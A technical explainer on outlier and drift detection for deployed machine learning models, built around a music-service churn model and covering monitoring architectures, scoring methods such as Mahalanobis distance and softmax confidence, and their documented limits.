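# Outlier detection for deployed models: telling data problems from model problems, and the risk of acting automatically

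## Inputs, predictions and outliers in a deployed model

Outlier detection for deployed models compares each input that a machine learning model receives in use with the data it learned from, and marks the inputs that look unlike that data. A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It is deployed once people or programs send it live inputs and use its predictions. The training distribution is the pattern that the past examples follow, both in what they look like and in how often each kind occurs. Models often do badly on inputs from outside this distribution. They can also be confidently wrong there, which is why Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*, treat outlier detection as a way to find predictions that nobody should rely on.

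### From a listening log to a discount

The music streaming company KKBox released its customer records for a contest to predict churn, which is when customers cancel or let a subscription lapse. *Predicting Customer Churn* (Gregory, 2018) describes the winning model. The raw records are a log of what each customer played each day, a table of payments and cancellations, and a table of personal details. Code turns these records into features, the numbers that the model takes as its input, such as the seconds of music played last month or the change from one month to the next. Gregory tried 208 features and kept 76.

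Computing a feature involves choices. In one of Gregory's examples, a customer last logs in on 30 January. The feature "days since login" is 1 when the model predicts January's outcomes and 29 when it predicts February's, although the stored login date is the same. The model uses all the features to compute a probability that the customer will leave. The company can then act on that probability, for instance by sending an offer.

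An imaginary customer of such a service has subscribed for two years, renews by hand every month and usually plays about an hour of music a day. On the first of the month, the company runs the model on all its customers. The log has no rows for this customer for the past 30 days, so the code writes 0 for seconds played. The model's estimate of the customer's chance of leaving rises from 6 percent last month to 70 percent. A rule sends a half-price offer to anyone above 50 percent, and the email goes out that night.

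No program in that chain has crashed or returned an error, and zero is a valid number of seconds. The model receives the same 0 whether the customer stopped listening or the phone stopped sending its logs.

The company cannot solve the problem by discarding zeros, because a real zero is among the more useful things it can learn about a customer. In *Exploring Cumulative Effects in Survival Data Using Deep Learning Networks*, Yang and Yuan (2025) grouped former KKBox customers with long histories by how they listened. In groups making up 96 percent of these customers, listening began to fall about 60 days before the end and had nearly stopped 30 days before it. The risk of leaving depended heavily on whether customers listened at all and little on how long they listened, so a false zero corrupts the most informative part of the input.

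The damage depends on the customer's contract. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Early Is Early Enough?*, found that price, plan and automatic renewal provide most of the predictive power available for churn at KKBox, and that listening history adds little overall. It did improve predictions for people who renew by hand, who were 28 percent of the customers in the main analysis and 86.6 percent of those who left. The imaginary customer belongs to that group.

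### Why monitoring watches inputs and predictions

The most direct way to check the model's prediction for this customer is to wait for the label, meaning the true outcome for a request. Here, the label is whether the customer left. KKBox counts a customer as gone when no new subscription has started within 30 days of the old one's expiry. If the company makes its prediction on 1 March and the subscription runs out on 31 March, the label arrives on 30 April, sixty days after the email. Even then, the label may not show whether the model was right, because a customer who took the half-price offer and stayed might have stayed anyway.

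Some applications don't have this problem. Klaise and colleagues point out that labels arrive almost immediately in internet advertising. In medical imaging, however, a specialist has to take the time to produce each label, and specialists disagree.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how late labels affect an alarm that compares a model's predictions with those labels. In the simulation, the inputs to a classifier for a mental-health outcome gradually changed, and the share of its positive predictions that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not go off before the simulation ended.

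So monitoring has to rely on the input and the prediction, which are available at the moment of the request. These are not always good stand-ins. In the same simulation, none of the monitors that worked without labels gave a reliable signal of the decline. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a shift in a model's predictions can be seen without labels, but does not establish that the predictions have got worse. Their review also suggests that there is limited evidence for monitoring methods. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live use.

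### Outliers, drift and their neighbours

An outlier is a single request whose input, or combination of input and prediction, is unlike the reference data, usually a sample of the training data. For example, an account that plays music 23 hours a day is an outlier, but there may be nothing wrong with it, since a café could own it.

Drift is a change in the distribution of many requests. For example, it is drift if customers listen an average of ten minutes less a day after the summer holidays begin, even if each customer still looks ordinary.

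An out-of-distribution input comes from outside the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, while a rare European sign is within them. But the model may not have learned the rare sign either if only a few training images show it.

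An adversarial input is one that somebody has made to deceive the model, such as a photograph whose pixels have been changed slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026), a study of image classification, separates these malicious inputs from ones sent by accident. A music service could receive adversarial inputs too. For example, a subscriber who has heard that inactive customers get half-price offers might play everything through a friend's account for a month, so that their own account shows zero listening. That zero is adversarial because the subscriber intended to deceive, but no feature records the intention.

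Papers use "outlier" and related terms inconsistently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022) defines an outlier as an improbable member of the normal distribution, such as a Falabella, a very small breed, among horses. It calls a zebra an anomaly, because a zebra belongs to a different distribution, and a picture of a flower out-of-distribution for a classifier of animals. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reserves "outlier detection" for finding the members of a complete dataset that differ from the rest. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), "out-of-distribution" can mean anything from a change in the weather or the camera to a change in what the picture shows.

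The finer distinctions are hard to apply to live requests. A detector can measure how far an input is from its reference data, but it cannot distinguish a Falabella from a zebra by that distance. The broad sense of "outlier" fits this situation best, and it includes out-of-distribution inputs as well as adversarial inputs that look unusual.

### Drift without outliers, and outliers without drift

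Data can drift unmistakably without containing a single outlier. Suppose that customers in the training data listen for an average of 60 minutes a day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 30 minutes, and that the average then falls to 50. A customer who listens for 50 minutes is only a third of a standard deviation below the old average, which is unremarkable. But across 10,000 customers, chance alone moves the average by only about 0.3 minutes (30 divided by the square root of 10,000). The ten-minute drop is about 33 times that.

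Conversely, suppose the average otherwise stays at 60 minutes a day, but one steady listener's month is recorded as zero. That lowers the average over 10,000 customers by 0.006 minutes, or about a third of a second, which no sensible drift test would detect. Yet the zero is very odd for a customer who had listened for an hour a day for two years.

Hojjati and colleagues describe collective anomalies, which are groups of items that look abnormal together even though each item looks normal alone. One example is a rapid run of expensive purchases on one credit card. A detector that scores purchases one at a time could classify them all as normal.

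Drift checks and outlier checks also inform different decisions. Evidently AI, which makes monitoring software, says in its *Q&A* (2021) that a drift check is used to decide whether to keep trusting the model as a whole, while an outlier check is used to decide whether to trust a single prediction. Teams usually respond to drift by retraining the model, and to an outlier by handling that case differently, for example by giving it to a person. A drift test should therefore ignore a single broken input, but an outlier test should be sensitive enough to catch it.

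Drift comes in several forms, and monitoring only the inputs will miss one of them. Here, x is the input and y is the label.

- In covariate shift, p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes, while p(y | x), the chance of each outcome given the input, stays the same. The summer fall in listening is an example if quiet customers are no likelier to leave than before.
- In label shift the overall frequency of each outcome, p(y), changes, but the inputs that go with each outcome, p(x | y), do not.
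- In concept shift p(y | x) changes. In its pure form the inputs do not change at all.

The MIT lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* illustrate concept shift with a shopping recommender in March 2020. People browsed much the same pages as before the pandemic, but those who watched travel videos had stopped buying plane tickets. Every input looked normal, but the predictions were wrong. Only labels, or something close to them, can reveal concept shift, which may partly explain why just two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed monitor it.

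### Scores, thresholds and flags

A detector gives each request an outlier score, s(x), which is higher for more unusual inputs. It flags the request when s(x) is greater than a threshold, t, that someone has chosen. Methods differ in how they compute s(x), but nearly all of them compare it with a threshold.

To judge a detector, its makers need test data in which the outliers are already known. Suppose 40 of 10,000 requests are outliers, and the detector flags 30 of them along with 100 of the 9,960 ordinary requests. The true positive rate is the share of outliers that it flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary requests that it flags, here 100 out of 9,960, or about 1 percent. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but can't increase either, so the best setting depends on how much harm a missed outlier does compared with an unnecessary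 flag.

Precision is the share of flags that are not false alarms, where a false alarm is a flag on a request in which nothing needs fixing. If the 100 ordinary requests are all in order, precision is at most 30 out of 130 flags, or 23 percent, which is the figure many textbooks would give. But some of the 30 outliers will be like the café, odd and correctly handled. If ten are, only 20 of the 130 flags point to anything that needs fixing, and precision is 15 percent. Those ten requests were correctly flagged as outliers, but the person who investigated them still wasted an afternoon.

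Papers on detection most often report the AUROC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input, with ties counting as half. If two outliers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary inputs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair an outlier with an ordinary input. The outlier scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

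The same measure works for any score that ranks cases. Han and colleagues use it for the churn model itself, where it is the chance that the model ranks a customer who left above one who stayed. Among customers who renew manually, the measure was 0.63 with contract and profile data alone and 0.71 with 120 days of listening data added.

A detector with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when outliers are rare, because precision depends heavily on how rare they are and AUROC does not. Papers also differ on which class they count as positive. Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as positives, so a false positive in their survey is an anomaly that the detector let through.

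Suppose a detector was running on the first of the month and flagged the customer with the zero. The flag shows only that a score passed a threshold, and the right remedy depends on what produced the score. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, give a parallel case involving drift. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop in the data behind a churn model. The right response is to wait if the cause is a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, to retrain the model if it is a competitor's sale, and to repair the data pipeline if it is a fault there. The alert looks the same in all three cases. Meanwhile, the company's systems have to do something with the customer that same night, even if they only send the offer or hold it back, so the company also has to settle what they may do before anyone has looked into the flag.

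## How a detector is attached to a running model

The music service could connect an outlier detector to its churn model in two places. An in-line detector scores the input before the prediction leaves the system, so a flag can hold back both the 70 percent estimate and the email offer. A detector that runs alongside the model receives copies of the input and the prediction after the model has answered. Its flag may reach an engineer the next morning, after the customer has received the offer.

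An in-line check can delay the answer. Suppose the model takes 20 milliseconds and the detector takes 30. If the detector has to finish before the model starts, the answer takes 50 milliseconds. If the two start together and the system waits for both, it takes 30. If the detector runs alongside the model and the system doesn't wait for it, the answer takes 20 milliseconds however slow the detector is. An in-line detector can also fail, so its owners have to decide in advance whether a crash should stop all predictions or let them through unchecked.

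The delay hardly matters for the monthly churn run, because nobody is waiting for an answer. The company could score all its customers and run the detector over the results before sending the emails.

Seldon, a company that makes software for running models, lets users attach a detector on a side branch or as a gate. Seldon's *Pipelines* describes a pipeline as connected steps, some of which lead to the output that the caller waits for. A detector on a side branch adds no wait. A detector used as a gate can raise an error, which aborts the pipeline, or control a trigger, which lets a later step run only if the detector has produced a particular result.

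An in-line detector can flag an input without blocking the prediction. In Seldon's tutorial *Production image classifier with drift and outlier monitoring*, the flag and the prediction come back in the same response. The tutorial's model rated one picture 88 percent likely to be a frog. With random noise over part of the picture, it gave 65 percent for cat and 34 percent for frog. The detector flagged the altered picture, but the response still contained the wrong answer, and a program that ignores the flag would accept that answer.

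### From payload logger to alert

Klaise and colleagues, who worked at Seldon, described an asynchronous design, in which the model never waits for the detector. It works as follows:

1. A request arrives, and the model answers it as usual.
2. A payload logger copies the request and the response and sends the copies out as events, which are small messages that other programs can pick up.
3. An event broker from the open-source project Knative receives the events. Rules called triggers determine which programs get them.
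4. The outlier detector scores its copy. Drift detectors and detectors of adversarial inputs can receive the same events.
5. The detector sends out its result as a new event, which other programs turn into an alert or put into storage.

The broker separates the model from the detectors, so a team can give each as much computing power as it needs. Detectors can shut down when no requests are coming in. Klaise and colleagues ran no experiments on the design, so they don't report how long a flag takes to arrive.

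Some current software still uses almost the same design. According to Seldon's *ML data events monitoring*, the company's Enterprise Platform uses a Knative broker to send each prediction event to both a log and the outlier detector. KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with Alibi Outlier/Drift Detector* documents the same arrangement for KServe, one of the two systems that Klaise and colleagues used, then under a different name. According to Seldon's *Payload Logging*, the logger can copy requests, responses or both. If a team copies only requests, the detector doesn't receive the predictions.

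In Seldon Core 2, the newer version of the company's main product, every step now reads its data from one stream and writes its results to another, using the messaging system Kafka, according to Seldon's *Dataflow with Kafka*. If a detector goes down, the requests wait in the stream until it is back. The streams also keep the data from every step, which helps anyone who later has to find out where a value went wrong.

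Core 2 still keeps drift detection off the path the caller waits for. In the image classifier tutorial, the drift detector tests pictures in batches of 20, so if they arrived one at a time, the first would have to wait for the other 19. The outlier detector has moved onto the output path. The tutorial also shows why a system might need both detectors. On a batch of 20 artificially brightened pictures, the outlier detector flagged none, but the drift detector flagged the batch.

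### What a detector can be given

A detector's position determines when it can act. What it can detect depends on the data that it receives.

| Data the detector receives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Missing or malformed records, before any code fills the gaps | Errors in the feature code or the model |
| Computed features | Odd values, or odd combinations of values, in what the model receives | Whether a 0 is a measurement or a filled gap |
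| Internal activations, the intermediate numbers inside a neural network | Abnormal computation, for instance from damaged weights | Wrong answers that come from normal-looking computation |
| Prediction and confidence | Rare predictions and unusual hesitation | Confident mistakes that look like ordinary predictions |
| Pipeline metadata, such as row counts, job times and software versions | A failed import or a new app version behind odd values | Whether the model handles the input correctly |

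If the quiet customer's log contained 30 days of listening but the feature was 0, a detector that compared the two would expose a bug in the feature code. If the log is empty, the comparison shows nothing wrong, and the company needs metadata, such as when the phone last contacted the server, to trace the cause.

Teams do not always capture the data they want to check. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitoring service from AWS, Amazon's cloud company. The service records what customers send to their models, but some customers send compressed data, or data that the feature code has yet to process. Almost half of the service's customers therefore added their own code to convert the records before or after the analysis.

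### Faults that the inputs cannot show

A detector that receives only inputs computes a score s(x) from the input x. The model computes its prediction f(x, w) from the input and from its weights w, the numbers it learned in training. If something damages the weights, f(x, w) can change completely while s(x) stays the same, so the detector flags the same requests as before.

An experiment by Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, shows what the other signals add. TERMon is a hardware monitor for models on small devices, where a memory fault or an attacker can flip bits in the stored weights. It checks eight signals:

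- the mean and standard deviation of the input
- the mean activation and the share of zeros in the network's first layer, and the largest activation in a later layer
- the probability of the top class, its lead over the second class, and the entropy of the output, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more classes

Sateesan and Dushku ran an undamaged image classifier on 50,000 training images and recorded the range of each signal for each predicted class, leaving out the most extreme 0.0625 percent of values at each end. TERMon flags a prediction if any signal falls outside its range for the predicted class. With eight signals and two ends each, the cut-offs add up to 1 percent, so TERMon should flag at most about 1 percent of ordinary inputs. On 8,000 test images, it flagged 1.03 percent.

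They then flipped random bits in the weights and ran 18 damaged versions of the model on the same 8,000 images. Eight versions stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original 84 percent accuracy, and TERMon flagged 1.0 to 1.1 percent of their predictions. The other ten lost 49.6 to 73.7 points, and TERMon flagged 66.5 to 100 percent of their predictions, or 88.1 percent on average. A simpler version of TERMon, with one range per signal for all classes, did just as well. In that version, the two input signals give the same result before and after the damage, so the extra flags must have come from the activations and outputs.

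The evidence is weaker than it would be from 18 independent models, because these 18 come from only three sequences of bit flips, each tested at six stages. In a second set of tests, with weights stored in 8 bits, TERMon flagged every prediction of the five badly damaged models. But all five had weights that were no longer valid numbers, which a much simpler check could have found.

TERMon was far worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When a classifier trained to recognise animals and vehicles received photographs of house numbers, TERMon flagged only 13.6 percent of them. The entropy signal had an AUROC of 0.836 on this task, but it caught only 2.8 percent of the house numbers when the threshold allowed 1 percent false positives, because some ordinary images leave the model just as uncertain.

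TERMon also would not detect a mistake that the model learned in training. It takes its ranges from the model's own behaviour, so such a mistake counts as normal.

Damaged weights affect one prediction after another, so TERMon raises an alarm only when it has flagged at least two of the last three. If it flags each prediction independently with probability p, the chance of an alarm in any window of three is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For a healthy model, p = 0.0103, which gives a chance of about 1 in 3,100. A camera that classifies ten images a second would therefore raise a false alarm about every five minutes. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags out of six would cause one false alarm in 9.2 million predictions and still catch the least conspicuous of the harmful faults within twelve predictions 93.6 percent of the time. However, successive camera images resemble each other, so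 their flags are unlikely to be independent, and the real rates could be quite different.

TERMon's decision circuit adds a delay of only two clock cycles, about 15 billionths of a second. This excludes the time the prototype takes to compute the eight signals on an ordinary processor.

### Monitors that summarise many requests

AWS's SageMaker Model Monitor and LinkedIn's AlerTiger both run alongside the model. They mainly analyse summaries of many requests, so they are better at finding drift or a fault that affects many customers than at finding one unusual customer.

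Model Monitor saves inputs and outputs to disk, uploads them to storage and analyses them in hourly batches. A random delay of up to 20 minutes keeps the analyses from all starting at once, so a request that arrives at 10:05 waits between 55 and 75 minutes before its analysis begins. The service compares each batch with a baseline, usually from the training data, and checks for problems such as missing columns, wrong data types and shifted averages. Nigenda and colleagues give the example of a lender that made the applicant's age optional. The model had always received an age in training, and Model Monitor reported the change.

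According to AWS's *Data and model quality monitoring with Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, the service stops capturing requests when the disk gets too full, so that the model can keep returning predictions. The monitor could therefore lose data during a traffic surge, when a team may well want that data.

Nigenda and colleagues found that capturing data changed processor and memory use by less than 1 percent. In a simulation, retraining a model when its error rose gave better accuracy than retraining it the same number of times on a fixed schedule. In a third test, on about 200 records from public census data, bias alarms were right more than 80 percent of the time when the bias was either large or within the accepted range. None of these tests measures how many real faults the service finds or how many of its alerts are false.

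AWS has since closed Model Monitor to new customers, but existing customers can keep using it. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends replacements built on Evidently AI's software. One of them, by default, sends an alert when more than 30 percent of the features drift. In a model with 76 features, like Gregory's, at least 23 would have to drift. The alert would not go off if a broken import set every customer's listening time to zero but affected only a few features. Teams can change the threshold, and another replacement has a default of 5 percent and lets them name critical features.

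AlerTiger works on daily summaries. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AlerTiger*, divide it into four steps.

1. **Statistics.** A daily job computes the mean, spread and quantiles of each feature and of the model's output. It also computes coverage, the share of values that are neither missing nor a default such as zero.
2. **Detection.** A neural network uses the previous 14 or 28 days to forecast each statistic, with an upper and a lower bound. A second network estimates the probability that the actual value is an anomaly. AlerTiger marks the value if it lies outside the bounds and this probability is at least 0.2.
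3. **Filtering and grouping.** The system drops anomalies that last less than two days, that are too small, or that affect a model with less than 3 percent of its product's traffic. By default, one remaining anomaly in any feature is enough for an alert about the model.
4. **Alerting.** The model's owners get an email with charts of the abnormal features, their importance to the model and its traffic.

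The size filter requires the forecast error to be at least 1.3 times the distance between the bounds. If AlerTiger forecasts an average of 60 minutes, with bounds of 55 and 65, the actual average has to be at least 13 minutes off.

Xu and colleagues evaluated AlerTiger on more than 1,000 LinkedIn models, with 18 periods that the models' owners had found worrying or had acted on. Without its filters, AlerTiger found all 18 with a precision of 0.47, which implies about 20 false alarms. Turning on all the filters removed about three false alarms and raised precision to 0.50, but AlerTiger then missed one of the 18. Prophet, a standard forecasting program, also found all 18, with a precision of 0.44, but took 14 hours compared with AlerTiger's 35 minutes. The 18 periods don't include problems that the owners never noticed, so the comparison doesn't measure how well either program detects those.

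AlerTiger has also found faults in live use. In one case, a change to LinkedIn's user interface altered how the site recorded members' activity, which shifted nine of a model's features. In another, several important features of a new model had the same value for every member because the live system was filling in defaults. The team paused the rollout until it had fixed the features.

### Detectors that learn from live traffic

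Klaise and colleagues distinguish detectors that are trained once, before deployment, from online detectors, which keep updating on live requests. A detector trained once gradually goes out of date. If customers permanently change how they listen, it will keep flagging the new habits until someone retrains it. An online detector adapts to such changes by itself, but it can also come to treat a fault as normal.

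Suppose a detector keeps a running average of one customer's daily listening. Each night it computes the new average as 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the day's minutes, and it flags any day more than 30 minutes from the average. The customer listens for an hour a day, so the average is 60. Then the phone stops sending its logs, and the detector receives a 0 every day. It flags the first seven zeros. By the eighth day the average has fallen to 28.7 minutes, so the detector stops flagging the zeros although the fault continues. After 30 days of zeros the average is about 2.5 minutes. If someone then repairs the connection, the detector flags the first correct reading of 60.

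Xu and colleagues ran into this problem, which they call over-adaptation, while building AlerTiger. AlerTiger's network is fixed after training, but its forecasts depend on recent history, so a fault that enters the history can shift the forecast towards the faulty values. The difference between the forecast and the observed value then becomes too small to trigger an alert, and the system cannot determine how long the anomaly has lasted. Xu and colleagues leave the latest three days out of the history, which delays the problem but doesn't remove it. From the fifth day of a fault, the history contains faulty values, and in the 14-day version it contains only faulty values by the fifteenth day. They chose three days as a compromise because some adaptation is useful in sparing owners repeated alerts about a change they already know of.

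A stricter remedy is to update the average only with values the detector has not flagged. The detector would then keep flagging the phone's zeros for as long as they kept coming. But it would also keep flagging the zeros of a customer who really had stopped listening, until somebody checked them and set the detector to accept them.

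## What an outlier score measures

Detectors differ in how they compute the outlier score, s(x). Some measure how improbable the input is, or how hard it is to reconstruct. Others measure how far the model's internal features for the input are from those for its training data, or how uncertain its prediction is. The same input can get a high score from one detector and a low score from another. As before, a higher score means a more unusual input, although many papers reverse the sign.

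### Improbable inputs

A density model estimates p(x), which is higher where the training data are more crowded. The usual outlier score is

s(x) = −log p(x)

Suppose again that daily listening follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 30. The score is then 4.3 + (x − 60)²/1800, which gives 4.3 for a customer who listens for 60 minutes, 6.3 for one who listens for none and 8.8 for one who listens for 150. The score measures how rare a value is in the training data, so 150 minutes a day counts as more unusual than zero. The quiet customer's zero stands out only if the density model also receives data from that customer's earlier months.

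An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. It learns from ordinary data, so it should rebuild ordinary inputs well and strange ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose the input is a customer's listening in three successive months, in hours a day, and most customers hardly change from month to month. An autoencoder that can keep only one number might keep the average and use it for all three months. It rebuilds a steady customer, (1, 1, 1), exactly, for a score of 0. It rebuilds a customer who stops listening in the third month, (1, 1, 0), as (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), for a score of 0.67. A café that plays music all day, (23, 23, 23), is far rarer than the customer who stops, but the autoencoder rebuilds it exactly, so it also gets a score of 0. This is because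 the score measures whether the input follows the patterns that the autoencoder uses to compress data.

### Unfamiliar features

A neural network computes its prediction from its internal activations, which are also called features. These internal features are different from the features that code computes from a listening log, which are the network's input. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's internal features are from the nearest class in the training data:

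s(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of internal features, μ_c is its average over the training examples of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Strictly, this is the squared distance. The inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data hardly vary.

Suppose a churn network has two uncorrelated internal features, with variances of 9 and 0.25. The average is (0, 0) for customers who stay and (10, 0) for customers who leave. An input with features (3, 0) scores 3²/9 = 1, and an input with features (0, 2) scores 2²/0.25 = 16. The second input is closer in a straight line to the average for customers who stay, but it is much more unusual because the second feature is rarely more than 1 away from zero.

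The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's representation of an input is from its representations of the training data. Two very different inputs get the same distance if the network computes the same features for both.

### Unsure predictions

A classifier's last layer produces a number z_c for each class c, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

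Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, to look for outliers and ordinary mistakes alike. They found that it tends to be higher for correct predictions than for either. As an outlier score, it becomes

s(x) = 1 − max_c p_c

The churn model estimated the quiet customer's chance of leaving at 6 percent before the false zero and 70 percent after it, so this score rises from 0.06 to 0.30. But a customer with ordinary data and an estimated 50 percent chance of leaving scores 0.50. The score measures the model's uncertainty about which of its known classes to choose, and some ordinary customers are hard to classify.

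Entropy uses all the probabilities:

s(x) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have an outlier score of 0.4 if the score is one minus the maximum softmax probability. Their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95, because the second prediction is spread over more classes.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give the top class a probability of 0.88. The energy score, −log Σ_c exp(z_c), also depends on the logits' overall level. It is −2.1 for the first pair and −12.1 for the second, so the input with the smaller logits counts as more unusual.

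### What a classifier never had to learn

Training a classifier to separate its own classes doesn't require it to learn what would set a new kind of input apart from all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that neither the classifier's features nor its confidence can reliably show whether an input comes from another distribution.

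An image classifier trained on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95 percent accuracy. When it was given photographs of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because the model had not been trained to tell the two apart. Another classifier, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks and was as confident about them as about real trucks.

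Outlier scores from larger models also miss many outliers. Li and colleagues tested 14 of these models, using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the ordinary data and three other image collections as outliers. They set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95 percent of the ordinary images. The maximum softmax probability missed 66.5 percent of the outliers on average, and entropy, energy and the largest logit each missed over 60 percent. The largest model, trained on 142 million images, missed 45 to 56 percent of the outliers in ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the 1,000, depending on the score.

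Some of the errors come from ordinary images that are hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the models are less confident. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. The models were also so confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, that the scores did no better than chance.

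To test how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ordinary images and the outliers in question. A real detector doesn't have those outliers in advance. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate new images from the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which may be too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. A detector with a curved boundary might use information that the oracle misses.

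Much of the other error came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated a given set of outliers, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting the other outliers, so a team can't choose the right directions without knowing what its outliers will look like.

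### Teaching the model about outliers

One remedy is to show the model some outliers during training. This is called outlier exposure, and it adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

The first term is the average loss ℓ, or penalty, for the model's predictions f(x) on ordinary examples with labels y. The second is the average loss on the outliers x′, where the target u gives every class the same probability, so training makes the model's predictions on outliers as uncertain as possible. The weight α controls how much the second term counts, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.5.

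In their test, outlier exposure made the model better at detecting most collections of new classes, but not handwritten digits, which looked little like the outliers used in training. It also lowered the model's accuracy by over 10 percent on images of known classes that came from other sources or had noise, blur or other damage. For a company whose customers send blurry photographs, that loss could easily outweigh the better detection.

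Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A third approach measures uncertainty about the model itself, for instance by training several models and checking how much they disagree. However, this uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, even though outliers still occur. In a small test with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added ordinary training data.

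### Why density models also fail

A density model does learn about the distribution of inputs, so it might seem the right tool for judging where an input came from. But it supplies only half of what that judgement needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an outlier are proportional to

p(x | outlier) / p(x | ordinary)

The density model estimates the denominator. The numerator depends on what the outliers are like, and the training data contain no information about that.

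In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers follow the same curve shifted to mean 2. A perfect density model scores inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A bad model that wrongly centres the ordinary data at −3 gives higher inputs higher scores, and its AUROC is 0.92, the best that any score can achieve here. If the outliers were centred at −2 instead, the perfect model would still get 0.86, but the bad one would get 0.08. The bad model therefore did better by luck, but the example shows that a model that describes the ordinary data better doesn't always detect outliers better.

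The same thing happened with real images. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier, and as they deliberately made the fit worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved. They also tested a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. It detected photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

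Density also depends on the level of detail. Suppose the training data contain as many dogs as cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 breeds of cat. If a density model learns how common each breed is, any one dog breed will be about 100 times less probable than any one cat breed. The score would then make every dog look suspicious, which doesn't help someone find pictures that show neither animal.

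Some researchers instead measure typicality, meaning whether an input resembles the bulk of the data. The most probable input may not be typical. Suppose a churn model has 76 features, as in Gregory's winning entry, and that they are independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest for a customer who is exactly average on every feature, but almost no customers are close to that point, because the usual distance from it is about √76, or 8.7. Whether the perfectly average customer counts as typical depends on which measure someone chooses. That customer is very unusual by distance, but perfectly typical by the average of the 76 values, which is 0.

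*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that, without further assumptions, it can be impossible to learn to detect outliers from ordinary data alone, even if the distributions of ordinary inputs and outliers don't overlap. Any finite sample of ordinary data is consistent with infinitely many possibilities for where the outliers lie. Detection becomes learnable under extra conditions, such as when a known minimum distance separates ordinary inputs from outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to meet such conditions.

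### Wrong predictions instead of foreign inputs

All these objections assume that the detector should determine where an input came from. A company that sends out discounts may care more about whether the prediction is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for this standard in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, where they define a perfect monitor as one that rejects an input exactly when the model's prediction is wrong.

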